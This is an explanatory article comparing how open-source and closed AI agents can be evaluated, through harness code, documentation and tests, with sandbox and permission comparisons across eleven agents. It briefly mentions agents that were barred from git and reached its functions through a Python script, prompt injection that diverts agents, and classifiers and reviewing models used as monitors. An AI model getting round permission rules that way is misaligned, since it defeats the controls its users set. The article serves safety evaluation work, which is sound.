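# Can open-source and closed-source AI agents be evaluated to the same standard?

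## What is open and what is closed in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or using a browser, with limited human involvement. People use agents to write and test code, fill in web forms, and turn files and e-mail into finished documents. An agent that can act on a real computer or account can also do damage there, so buyers, researchers and regulators want to know how it behaves before people rely on it. They test it, read its code where they can, study what its maker has published, and look at what went wrong in earlier use.

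How much of this they can do depends on how the developer released the agent. Some developers publish the software, so anyone can read it, run it and keep a copy. Others offer a finished product and keep its workings private. Because an agent has several parts, a developer can also publish one part and withhold another.

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and the outputs or actions that follow. White-box access means access to a system's internals. For a model, these are its trained parameters and the intermediate values it computes while running, and for ordinary software, they are the source code. A pinned version is an exact, retrievable release of a system, so that someone can later check a finding on the same release. A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and safeguards of a model or agent.

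### The model and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. To delete a file or open a web page, it needs a program that reads its output, recognises a request for an action, carries the action out and feeds the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. It includes the loop, the tools, the memory, the permission checks and whatever isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Many texts call the harness a scaffold.

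*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists the sandbox and the permission model separately because they are easy to confuse. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, network addresses and processes the agent's commands can reach. A permission model determines which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking. Either can fail while the other holds. For example, a sandbox that confines an agent to one project folder does not stop it from wiping that folder.

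An agent's test results depend on both the model and the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile-app programming tasks on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% in the harness of Cursor, a commercial code editor, and 2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The comparison did not equalise computing effort. Safety results also vary with the set-up. OpenAI reported from preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the assigned task could fall more than 100-fold under its production harness and system prompt, compared with the set-up it used for research evaluations. This is one developer's figure for one evaluation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model's safety results apply to every agent built on it.

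Developers train some models for a particular harness, so the model and the harness are not always fully separate. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex for the open-source harness behind Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent. Someone who downloads that harness and attaches a different model gets a working agent, but not the combination that OpenAI tuned.

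### Four cases of openness

AI agents fall into four cases, depending on which parts are public and where the closed ones run. An open-source agent has public harness code, but the model it calls may be closed. A fully open agent also has public model weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. In a closed agent, outsiders can inspect neither the harness source nor the model. Closed agents divide further into those that run on the user's machine and those that run on the vendor's, because software on the user's machine leaves more traces.

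OpenCode is fully open only when it runs a downloaded open-weight model. According to aicentral's *Escape Velocity*, it can route requests to more than 75 model providers or run models on local hardware. When it calls Claude over the internet, it is an open harness with a closed model, so readers can't tell from the product's name whether the agent is fully open. Some Chinese vendors, including Alibaba with Qwen Code and Moonshot AI with Kimi CLI, release open-weight models together with their own harnesses.

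Codex CLI is the standard example of an open harness that calls a closed model. OpenAI publishes the harness under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and keeps the models on its servers. OpenClaw, a community-built personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps, is also an open harness that usually calls a closed model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closed but installed on the user's machine. ChatGPT Agent was closed and hosted. It worked in a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with a browser and a terminal, and the user followed it from a chat window. OpenAI has since replaced it with ChatGPT Work.

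The meaning of "open" varies across the literature. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) defines open agentic systems partly by whether third parties can add tools to them, and by that definition counts Claude Code and Cursor as open. For models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Even an agent that is fully open in the sense used above may therefore use a model whose origin is undocumented. *When Openness Fails* (2025) adds that most people may lack the computing power to modify a model even if its licence lets them.

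### What an outsider can see in each layer

An evaluator might want to inspect six layers of an agent. The table gives the usual position for each of the four cases.

| Layer | Fully open, run locally | Open harness, closed model (Codex CLI, OpenClaw) | Closed, installed (Claude Code) | Closed, hosted (ChatGPT Agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Public | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Harness code | Public | Public | Scrambled; one version leaked | Hidden |
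| System prompt | Visible | Visible as sent | Partly visible in outgoing requests | Hidden |
| Server-side components | None | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Deployment settings | Options public; users' choices private | Options public; users' choices private | Options documented; users' choices private | Some options documented; users' choices private |
| Logs of one's own runs | Complete, if recorded | Complete on the harness side | Session transcripts | Conversation, browsing history and screenshots |

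Public weights allow the deepest inspection. An outsider can keep the exact model indefinitely, examine its internal activity, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites scholarship arguing that such outside scrutiny reveals flaws sooner and makes evaluations more credible. An evaluator of a closed model sees only its responses, and may not know whether they all come from the same model. Hagar (2026) warns in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* that the model name a researcher requests from a provider may not always refer to the same underlying model. Hagar's software for experiments on agents can therefore run trials in random order, so that a change by the provider partway through is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the experiment.

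The four cases differ most in their harness code. When a harness is public, researchers can name the exact code they studied. Barbaste and colleagues pinned Codex CLI at release 0.144.1 and OpenClaw at 2026.6.11, while Hagar pinned Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, at 0.85.1. Public code can still be long. Codex, for example, has about 1.1 million lines. Claude Code's program file is on the user's disk, but vendors normally scramble closed code before they ship it. *Inside Claude Code* explains that version 2.1.88, published at the end of March 2026, accidentally included a file that undid the scrambling and exposed more than 512,000 lines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Copies spread within hours,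 and researchers have used them since.

Leaked source code of that kind soon goes out of date. By July 2026 Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206, but Barbaste and colleagues still had only the March source and cautioned that the current program might differ from what they described. Outsiders don't get even a program file for a hosted agent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work has Codex technology built in. Some of the code it runs may well be public, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code matches the running code.

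The system prompt is the text that a harness places before the user's request to tell the model what it is for, which tools it has and which rules apply. In an open harness, a reader can find it in the source code. The full text that reaches the model is harder to predict, since the harness assembles it at run time from project instructions, stored memories, tool descriptions and earlier results. Hagar's software therefore saves the complete context before each call to the model. Users of an installed closed agent can recover some of this text. Anthropic's public *Changelog* for Claude Code mentions logging of raw request bodies, which contain what the harness sends to the model. Users of a hosted agent have no equivalent way to inspect it.

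Server-side components are parts that run on the vendor's machines, such as a safety classifier that screens requests or a router that chooses between models. Every agent that calls a closed model depends on the vendor's machines, however open its harness. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic introduced a server-side check that rejected subscription logins from any program other than Claude Code. OpenCode stopped working with Claude for users who had logged in that way, although its code had not changed. A vendor could add or remove a safety classifier in the same way, with less visible effect. A fully open agent avoids this dependence only when its model runs on the user's own hardware. If the user rents the same open-weight model from a hosting company, the agent again depends on a server that the user cannot inspect.

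Vendors do describe some of these components. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, lists monitoring for prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or e-mail carries instructions meant to divert the agent. For the successor product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an "auto-review" in which the company's own models check important actions before they happen. A user can learn from these descriptions alone that a component exists, but not how often it misses something.

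Deployment settings are the choices a user or organisation makes when setting up the agent, such as which tools to connect, which websites to block and which actions need approval. Openness helps less here than elsewhere. Anyone can read Codex CLI's options and defaults, but a bank's configuration of Codex CLI is as private as its configuration of a closed product. Defaults can also vary between customers. The Claude Code changelog for release 2.1.251 refers to accounts whose sessions start in "auto mode", in which a classifier takes over many permission decisions, while other accounts start in the default mode. Two evaluators who install the same release on the same day could therefore test different behaviour.

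Logs record what the agent did in a particular run. With an open harness, a researcher can capture every request, tool call and file change, as Hagar does, but if the model is closed, the log doesn't cover what happens inside the provider's systems. Claude Code keeps transcripts of its sessions. In its documentation, Gertler and colleagues found no built-in record of the full configuration at the start of a run or of the configuration at the end, and only partial ways to reconstruct changes in between. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Agent, a customer's compliance logs showed the conversations but left out the agent's individual actions and the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. OpenAI says that the corresponding logs for ChatGPT Work do cover actions. In all four cases, outsiders see only the logs of their own runs unless someone shares others.

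Hosted products are also hard to pin to one version. ChatGPT Work launched in July 2026 on GPT-5.6, and by autumn OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) had announced another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, under the same product name. ChatGPT Agent is no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a test on it.

### How many agents fall into each case

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count of open and closed agents. It documents 30 prominent agents from public information as of 31 December 2025, 23 of which were fully closed at the product level. The other seven had a public harness or framework: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n's agents, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER's agent. Nearly all of the 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose weights are not public.

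Staufer and colleagues do not say how many of the seven were fully open, or how the 23 divide between installed and hosted products. The reliance on three closed model families still limits how many of the seven could be fully open. Chinese developers are the main exception, since they tend to run their own models, and Alibaba and ByteDance account for two of the seven. For most of the rest, "open-source agent" describes only the harness, and an outsider who reads all of its code will still find calls to a server they cannot inspect. Anyone with suitable hardware can assemble a fully open agent, but most people who use a well-known open-source agent are not running one.

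The count has also changed since then. OpenClaw, which became prominent in early 2026, is not in the Index. Google announced in May 2026 that Antigravity CLI, which ships without source code, would replace Gemini CLI, one of the seven open harnesses. In June, Google ended Gemini CLI service for consumer accounts.

### Three meanings of "the same standard"

When someone asks for open and closed agents to meet the same standard, they may be asking for any of three things.

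People who ask for the same standard may want the same tests, with identical tasks and scoring and the results in one table. Any agent that accepts instructions can take part, because black-box tests don't require access to its internals. Other people may want the same kinds of evidence, so that if the evidence for one agent includes a source-code review, a system card and complete logs, the evidence for the other must too. Or they may want the same confidence, meaning that an evaluator accepts a safety claim about either agent only once the remaining doubt is below the same level, whatever evidence is used.

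The claim "the agent asks before deleting files" could be true in several ways. The system prompt may tell the model to ask, which works only if the model follows the instruction. Or the harness may intercept each deletion and wait for the user's approval, whatever the model has decided. Gertler and colleagues stress that guidance the model reads is not an enforced rule, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. Designers often use both. OpenDev, the terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), has five safety layers, including guardrails in the prompt and an approval system in the running code.

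Whether the claim is true also depends on the agent's settings. Claude Code's documented permission modes include one named "bypassPermissions". In its auto mode, according to Anthropic's description, reproduced by thezvi in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, safe actions go ahead automatically and a classifier blocks risky ones. An agent in that mode might refuse a dangerous deletion and carry out a harmless one without asking the user about either. The claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies the version and the mode.

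Suppose an evaluator fixes the settings and gives the same 100 deletion tasks to an open-source agent at a pinned version and to a hosted closed agent. Both agents ask for confirmation before every deletion. If an agent has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For 100 trials, that is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that future use resembles the test tasks and that the agent stays the same.

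For the open-source agent, the evaluator can also read the code. If every route to a deletion, including a plain shell command, passes through an approval check, the evaluator has reason to be confident in situations the 100 tasks didn't cover. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the system prompt, the 100 successes depended on the model following it, and a malicious web page might get the model to ignore it. The hosted agent's evaluator can't tell from outside which design it uses, and so has only the 3% figure, which applies to the version running on the day of the test.

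Reading the code can also miss flaws. Release 2.1.251 of Claude Code fixed a flaw that let the file tools read or write outside the approved folder if someone swapped a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) after the permission check had passed. A reviewer might easily overlook this, and a hundred ordinary deletion tasks would almost certainly not trigger it.

Requiring the same kinds of evidence for both agents would not fix the comparison. The hosted agent would fail any standard that requires source code, however carefully it behaves, while ignoring source code for the sake of fairness would discard the best information about the open agent. Sometimes more evidence is available about the closed agent, since large closed vendors publish some of the most extensive safety reporting in the field and a small open-source project may have no test results of its own. An evaluator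 who requires the same level of confidence for both agents has to decide how much weight to give a vendor's system card, a few thousand further trials or a private inspection relative to code that anyone can read. The question is whether such different evidence can ever support the same claim about both agents with equal confidence, and for which claims.

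## What reading the source code shows

Someone who reads a harness's source code can follow every route from the model's request to an action on the computer, including routes that no test takes. Two studies from 2026 used source code to compare coding agents on a large scale. The first covered only agents whose developers had published the harness. The second also covered Claude Code, because a copy of its harness was circulating after the accidental exposure of March 2026.

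### Thirteen open agents

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the harnesses of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed commit (a recorded state of its code). He chose them from 22 candidates, excluding agents that were not designed for programming, largely duplicated another agent or had no readable source. Some are everyday tools, such as Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Aider. Research groups built others, such as SWE-agent and Agentless, mainly for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects.

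He described each agent along 12 dimensions in three groups. The control dimensions are the structure of the main loop, who decides the next step (the user, the harness or the model) and how the code implements the loop. The interface dimensions are the tools, the format for editing files, whether tools can become available during a session, how the agent finds relevant code, and how far the harness isolates the commands it runs. The resource dimensions are the record of past steps, the method for shortening that record when it grows too long, the choice between models, and memory that lasts across sessions.

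Each entry separately records what the code does, how Rombaut classified it, and the file and line where he found it, so a reader can accept an observation and still reject the classification. This is useful because 11 of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop and so don't fit a single type. The number of tools the model can call also varies, from none in Aider, where the user picks the files, to 37 in Moatless Tools.

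Some findings would be hard to obtain without reading the source code. When Agentless runs on Anthropic's models, the model calls an editing tool, and the harness returns the same success message for every call, whatever the model sent. The harness collects the edits and applies them later. Someone with only the log would see a series of successful edits and have no reason to doubt them.

Source code can also show that an agent is unable to do something. While AutoCodeRover searches a project for the cause of a bug, its model has eight tools, all read-only. A malicious file in the project might lead the model to attempt a deletion, but it has no tool for deleting anything. Tests alone can't establish that a deletion is impossible, however many trials pass without one.

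Reading the source code can also show that a restriction is weaker than its name suggests. OpenCode's harness blocks its planning agent from using the editing tools on most files, but the agent can still use the command line, and shell commands can also change files. A tester who gave the agent ordinary planning tasks might never see it change a file this way.

Rombaut worked alone, using AI coding assistants to find his way through unfamiliar code, trace calls and draft first summaries. He checked their output against the source. He later rechecked 296 of his claims, confirming 267 (90%), correcting 19 and accepting 10 as minor simplifications. He attributes most of the corrections to line numbers that had shifted between the analysis and the recheck. Line numbers in a pinned commit can't shift, so at least some of the readings must have used a different commit from the one he lists.

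Rombaut's second look at his own work will catch slips, but it is less likely to catch misunderstandings, and he may overlook the same things again. Some of the paper's totals are also slightly off. Rombaut counts eight agents with one type of loop but names only seven, and he counts ten agents written in Python when his table lists nine. These errors don't affect the findings about individual agents, and they are easy to spot because he printed the evidence next to his claims. Readers who doubt an entry can check the source file.

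### What leaving out closed agents costs

Rombaut excluded Claude Code, GitHub Copilot Workspace, Windsurf and the part of Cursor that runs on its maker's servers, because he could not read their code. Anthropic's public repository for Claude Code held only plugins, examples and documentation.

In discussing whether his findings hold beyond the agents he studied, he accepts that this biases the sample. Companies that keep their code private may design their agents differently because they face business constraints, have privileged access to their own models, and may care more about user experience than benchmark scores. He therefore says the taxonomy describes only open-source designs. The 13 agents are not a random sample of those either, and he makes no claim about how common each design is.

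Barbaste and colleagues' comparison of eleven harnesses includes Claude Code, so it provides a partial check on how much the exclusion matters. Claude Code broadly resembles the open agents. Like them, it runs a cycle of model call, action and result, finds code by keyword search rather than with a numerical index of meanings, and does not rely on a general-purpose agent framework.

Excluding closed agents matters more for particular safeguards. Codex CLI was the only agent in Rombaut's corpus with a second model that judges the risk of the first model's actions, but Claude Code, which is closed, had one too. Open projects have also borrowed from Claude Code. By July 2026, Codex CLI had copied the names of Claude Code's hooks (points at which the harness runs a user's own commands) almost word for word, and OpenHands could read its plugin format. A survey restricted to open code therefore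 misses a product that several open agents imitate. Claude Code can't represent all closed agents, though, because Cursor or Copilot Workspace may differ from the open designs in ways that it does not.

### Claude Code before and after the exposure

The exposure is a rough natural experiment because it let outsiders read one version of Claude Code's harness as they would read an open one. Previously, they could study Claude Code only through its behaviour, its documentation and a scrambled program file. Anthropic did not choose this version for its quality or prepare it for inspection, as people often worry a vendor will when it agrees to show its code.

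The source code made it possible to check several points about how Claude Code handles permissions. Barbaste and colleagues found three layers of control: the user's hooks, then a classifier, then a dialog that asks the user. Claude Code can also start sub-agents, which are further instances of the agent that each do part of a task. Sub-agents that run in the background have only the first two layers, and the harness refuses any action that would otherwise have required asking the user. The harness also counts refusals during a session and returns to asking the user after too many.

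The previous section's claim that "the agent asks before deleting files" is false for a background sub-agent in the March source. The failure is a cautious one, because the harness blocks any deletion that would have triggered a question. A tester could discover this only by thinking to test background sub-agents separately.

The source also showed that the harness assumed a tool was unsafe to run in parallel with others unless the tool's own code declared it safe, so forgetting the declaration slowed the agent rather than letting two tools write to the same file. Operating-system isolation was available, but users had to switch it on. The harness had no automatic check for an agent stuck in a loop.

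The source shows where the harness calls the classifier and what it does with the result, but not how often the classifier approves something harmful, because that depends on a model. The exposed file didn't include Claude's weights or anything that runs on Anthropic's servers.

These findings may not fully describe later versions of the program. Barbaste and colleagues write that it had changed considerably by July, but they could not measure the change without newer source code. They followed Anthropic's changelog but did not treat its entries as evidence about the code.

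The other harnesses in their study give an idea of the likely pace. They had kept the April versions of the agents in their first edition and compared them with the July versions:

- Codex CLI grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million.
- Mistral Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, grew by 77%.
- OpenHands moved its agent into a new set of packages.
- Aider, which volunteers now maintain, received only 18 changes.

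Three of the thirteen general observations in the study needed substantial revision after one quarter. The study concluded that inventories, such as the number of tools or the presence of a feature, go out of date within weeks, while broad structure lasts longer. The three layers of control in Claude Code are therefore more likely to have stayed the same than the behaviour of its background sub-agents, which is the kind of detail that safety claims often depend on.

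Findings about open agents go out of date just as quickly. Rombaut described a tool in Gemini CLI that let the model write to its own long-term memory, and by July Google had removed it. But anyone could compare the two versions, see that the tool was gone and correct the record. With Claude Code, outsiders can only probe the current program or look for hints in the software kit that Anthropic publishes for developers. Barbaste and colleagues call their analysis of Claude Code "the weakest link on reproducibility" for this reason, whereas the code of the other ten agents is in public repositories with its full history.

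An accidental release therefore supports claims about one past version. It can suggest what to test in the current product, but citing it as evidence of how Claude Code behaves today assumes that the relevant part has not changed.

### Sandboxes and permissions in eleven agents

The clearest safety results are about isolation and permission checks. The table follows the July comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, and the Claude Code entry comes from the March source.

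| Agent | Built-in isolation | Checks on individual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Yes, on Linux, macOS and Windows | Rule files, hooks and a reviewing model |
| Gemini CLI | Yes, on the same three systems | Four approval modes |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Risk ratings and a confirmation policy |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Configurable containers | Optional confirmation; limits on steps, cost and time |
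| Claude Code | Optional | Hooks, a classifier and a dialog with the user |
| Hermes | Only through a chosen backend, such as Docker | Pattern rules, twelve of which stay on in every mode |
| Mistral Vibe | None | Permission patterns for commands, files and web addresses |
| OpenCode | None | Rules that allow most actions inside the project |
| OpenClaw | None | Access scopes and approval for some actions |
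| Aider | None | Optional confirmation by the user |
| Pi | None | None by default |

Ten of the eleven agents have public code, and their isolation ranges from the strongest in the table to none. Claude Code, the one closed agent, is in the middle. Public code therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe. Pi's code is public, but Pi has weaker safeguards than Claude Code: its tools run every command with the full permissions of the user who started it, without checks. Evaluators can reliably discover this because they can read Pi's code.

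Codex CLI has the most elaborate protection. On Linux, its sandbox can cut off the network and make the file system read-only except for chosen folders. Even in those folders, it keeps the project's version history and the agent's own settings read-only. Rule files can include examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and Codex CLI checks them when it loads the file. If the reviewing model times out or returns a malformed answer, Codex CLI treats that as a refusal.

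Pi's developers left such protection out on purpose. They argue in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Instead, they offer isolation as an extension, along with a sample extension of about 80 lines that prompts the user before running dangerous commands. The argument has some force, since users who trust a weak barrier may take more risks. But anyone who installs Pi without adding anything has neither safeguard.

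OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder by default. It asks before the agent touches files elsewhere, reads files that typically hold passwords, or keeps repeating the same tool call. It has no list of dangerous commands. An evaluator can therefore reject the claim that OpenCode asks before deleting a project file under its default settings by reading the source code, without running 100 trials.

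Hermes, a general assistant from Nous Research, has a mode that lets it act without asking the user. Even then, it blocks twelve command patterns, including commands that erase the whole disk. Hermes reads the setting for this mode only at startup, so instructions hidden in a web page or plugin cannot turn it on mid-session. But when Hermes runs in a container, it skips its checks for dangerous commands unless the container can access folders on the host machine. A tester who finds that the checks work on a laptop therefore cannot assume they also work on a server.

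Neither the size of an agent's harness nor its openness is a reliable guide to whether it has a sandbox, so each agent has to be examined individually. The first edition of the study had suggested that large harnesses were the ones with sandboxes, because its two largest, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, both had one. But Hermes and OpenCode each have more than half a million lines of code and no operating-system isolation of their own.

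Careful readings of an agent's source code can still disagree about whether it has a sandbox. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI among the agents without isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues had already counted it in April as one of two with a sandbox for all three operating systems. They studied different versions, which may explain the disagreement. Rombaut may also have recorded the default behavior, whereas Barbaste and colleagues recorded what the code makes available. They differ on Mini-SWE-Agent too, which Rombaut classifies as using plain subprocesses and Barbaste and colleagues describe as having optional containers. A safety claim that an agent "has a sandbox" is therefore too vague unless it specifies the version and setting.

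A permission rule that matches the text of a command can also fail to stop the action it was meant to block, even when the source code shows that the rule is written as intended. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, mention reports of agents that were forbidden to use the version-control program git and reached the same functions through a Python script. They also expect, though they have not measured it, that most developers will tire of approving steps one by one and choose "allow all". If they are right, a well-built approval dialog protects fewer people than its code suggests.

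Their open-source environment, Terok, puts the isolation outside the coding agent by running it in a container. It treats the model, the instructions the model picks up and the code it writes as untrusted. If someone ran Pi or Claude Code this way, the container would limit which files and network addresses the agent could reach. An evaluator can check those limits without reading the agent's harness, so they are one of the few safeguards for which an open and a closed agent can have equally good evidence. The design depends on the container being secure, and it does not address whether the model's vendor is trustworthy.

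### What the code leaves open

The source code of a harness shows what the model is allowed to do, but not what it will choose to do within those limits. In the version of Codex CLI that Rombaut read, for example, a reviewing model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the harness blocked anything above 80. Anyone can verify that threshold in the code, but only trials can show whether the reviewing model would score a disguised attack above it. Codex CLI also has a tool that lets the model request wider access during a session, so the limits themselves may depend partly on what the model asks for and who answers.

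Rombaut states that he describes what the agents are built to do, not what he observed them doing. He ran no benchmarks, partly because their scores mix the effects of the model and the harness. Testers have to separate these effects with controlled comparisons.

The tools available to the model may not be fixed in advance. Codex CLI rebuilds its list of tools before each call to the model and includes any outside services the user has connected by then. Gemini CLI can run a separate program that supplies more tools. The source code shows how these agents add tools, but not which ones a particular company has installed.

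Instructions can also come from outside the published code. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI sends the prompts that Codex CLI uses for each model from its servers, along with settings for how that model uses tools. OpenAI can therefore change how the agent behaves without publishing a new version of the harness. Pinning a release of Codex CLI fixes the permission checks and the sandbox, but an evaluator has to save the prompts separately at the time of the test.

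Some developers are moving rules from the prompt to the harness, which makes reading the code more useful. Newer prompts for Codex CLI no longer tell the model not to commit changes to the project's history. A setting in the harness now governs commits, and a reader can check whether the code enforces it.

The agents that Barbaste and colleagues compared total roughly four million lines of code, which very few people will read in full. They concluded that none of the agents used a general-purpose framework after searching the dependency lists and import statements, though they note that this search could have missed a framework loaded less directly. Searching the code this way is sensible for a specific question but less suited to finding a flaw that nobody has thought of yet.

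Keeping up with changes to the code is even harder. Codex CLI grew by about half a million lines in roughly 90 days, or about 5,500 lines a day. A reviewer who fully understood the April version would have had to read that much every day to understand the July version, plus the existing lines that OpenAI rewrote.

Experienced readers make mistakes too. In July, Barbaste and colleagues corrected several from their April edition. They had described Codex CLI's rule files as written in a simple configuration format, when the rules were small programs. They had also missed a memory component of OpenClaw that was already in the version they examined. They could find and fix these errors because the old code was still available. If they made similar mistakes about Claude Code, it will be harder for anyone to tell. They also leave out line numbers because the code changes so fast, which makes their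 claims more work to check than Rombaut's.

Users and companies can change the agent further after its release, so someone has to examine the installation as well as the released source code. Nine of the eleven harnesses accept hooks, and nine accept skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that extend what the agent can do. In Pi, an extension can block a tool call or alter its arguments. Companies can impose their own restrictions on Codex CLI across all their employees' machines.

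### When an open project closes

Gemini CLI, which Google is replacing with the closed Antigravity CLI, was one of the most widely followed open agents. It had around 105,000 GitHub stars and a licence that let anyone reuse the code. Google ended the service for consumer accounts in June 2026, but customers with enterprise licences kept their access and continued to receive updates, according to Barbaste and colleagues. They base this on company announcements and release information, not on source code.

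Researchers can still retrieve the published code for Gemini CLI 0.50.0, the July release in the comparison, and check every finding about it. Others can continue to develop it, as Alibaba had already done with Qwen Code. This is of limited help to an evaluator who recommended Gemini CLI to consumers because its permission checks were open to inspection. Those consumers have to move to another program, and the earlier review doesn't cover Gemini CLI's successor, Antigravity CLI. Google may have reused some of the checks in Antigravity CLI, but outsiders can't read the source to confirm it.

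Claude Code's source code was readable for one version and then closed again, while the source code of Google's command-line agent stopped being readable within a few months. Any claim that a product is open-source therefore needs a date and a version number, as a test result does. For Antigravity CLI, outsiders have to start with what Google publishes about it and what they can observe when it runs.

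## What public documentation shows

Documentation is one kind of evidence that makers of both open and closed agents can supply. It includes manuals, security pages, system cards, research papers and company policies. Buyers can read it without special access or programming knowledge, but they see only what the developer chose to publish and often cannot check it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al.) counts the open and closed products among the 30 it covers and records what each developer had disclosed about safety.

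### How researchers compiled the Index

The team began with 95 candidate products, most of which they found by putting research questions to AI chatbots with web search. They kept agents that could work with little supervision, choose their own tools, change things on a computer and handle varied tasks. Each agent also had to be usable by the public without programming expertise, and it had to be prominent. Any one of three things counted as prominence: search traffic, 20,000 stars on GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had signed certain safety commitments.

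The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, covering the company, the technical design, the degree of autonomy, the agent's conduct towards websites and other people, and safety. Seven authors did this work, each taking the categories they knew best across all 30 agents so that different products would get similar treatment. At least one other author reviewed each entry, and the team discussed the 37 fields where they found discrepancies. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand.

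Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no experiments. Having a second reader made it less likely that someone misread a manual, but didn't show that the manual was accurate. Company staff could have pointed out inaccuracies. On 12 December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and gave it four weeks to correct them, but only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on just 4 of the 30 agents.

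For open-source agents, the team read the documentation and the readme files (the introductory pages of a code repository) but not the code. This treats all 30 agents alike but ignores the best evidence about the open ones. If the developers of an open agent had built a strong sandbox and never described it, the Index would show no sandbox, even though anyone could find it in the code.

### "None found" and "None"

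The AI Agent Index marks a field "None found" when its team looked for public information and found none, and "None" when the team confirmed that the feature is absent. Its *Browser Use* entry, on an open-source tool for automating tasks on websites, has "None" for actions that need the user's approval and "None found" for guardrails. A reader can conclude that Browser Use works without asking permission, but not that it lacks guardrails. The *Agent Builder* entry, on OpenAI's tool for assembling agents, has "None" for whether the agent identifies itself to people and "None found" for whether it identifies itself technically to websites.

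"None found" describes the public documentation and shouldn't be read as a claim about the product. A company that tests its agent thoroughly but keeps the results private gets the same entry as one that has never tested anything. Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, but caution that the developers of the others may have unpublished frameworks.

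An annotation that a feature is absent can also be wrong. The annotator gave Browser Use the highest autonomy rating after seeing no way for users to interact with it beyond assigning the task, but according to the same entry, users can pause or stop the agent at any time. Browser Use's code is public, so someone could read it to check which is correct.

### Where the gaps are

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Among the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) had no public information. If both counts use the same marker for missing information, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields (about 8%) had none.

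The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists eight safety fields for each agent: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (programmes through which outsiders report security flaws) and known incidents. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results.

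The gaps vary by type of agent:

| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety fields | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |

Enterprise agents are mostly platforms on which companies automate business processes. Browser agents operate web pages or the screen of a phone or computer. The chat group includes coding agents used from a terminal, such as Codex and Claude Code. These boundaries are loose. The AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise agent, but the paper in one place counts it among the five browser agents. Moving it to the browser group would leave enterprise agents at 66% and raise browser agents to 63%, so the order would stay the same.

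Makers of enterprise platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security, and leave customers to set up the guardrails. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reports that a security firm penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results. Many of these companies also hold certificates such as SOC 2, for which an auditor examines a company's security controls. Such a certificate can reassure a buyer about how the company handles data, but it isn't evidence that the agent would resist a malicious instruction in an e-mail.

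Missing safety information is a bigger concern for browser agents, because they act with the least supervision. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, has one of the highest autonomy ratings in the Index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations, third-party tests or benchmark results for Comet.

Chat agents have more safety information largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make seven of the twelve chat agents. The two agents with the least, Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer, are also chat agents, and each has only one of the eight safety fields filled. The developer therefore seems to matter more than the type of product.

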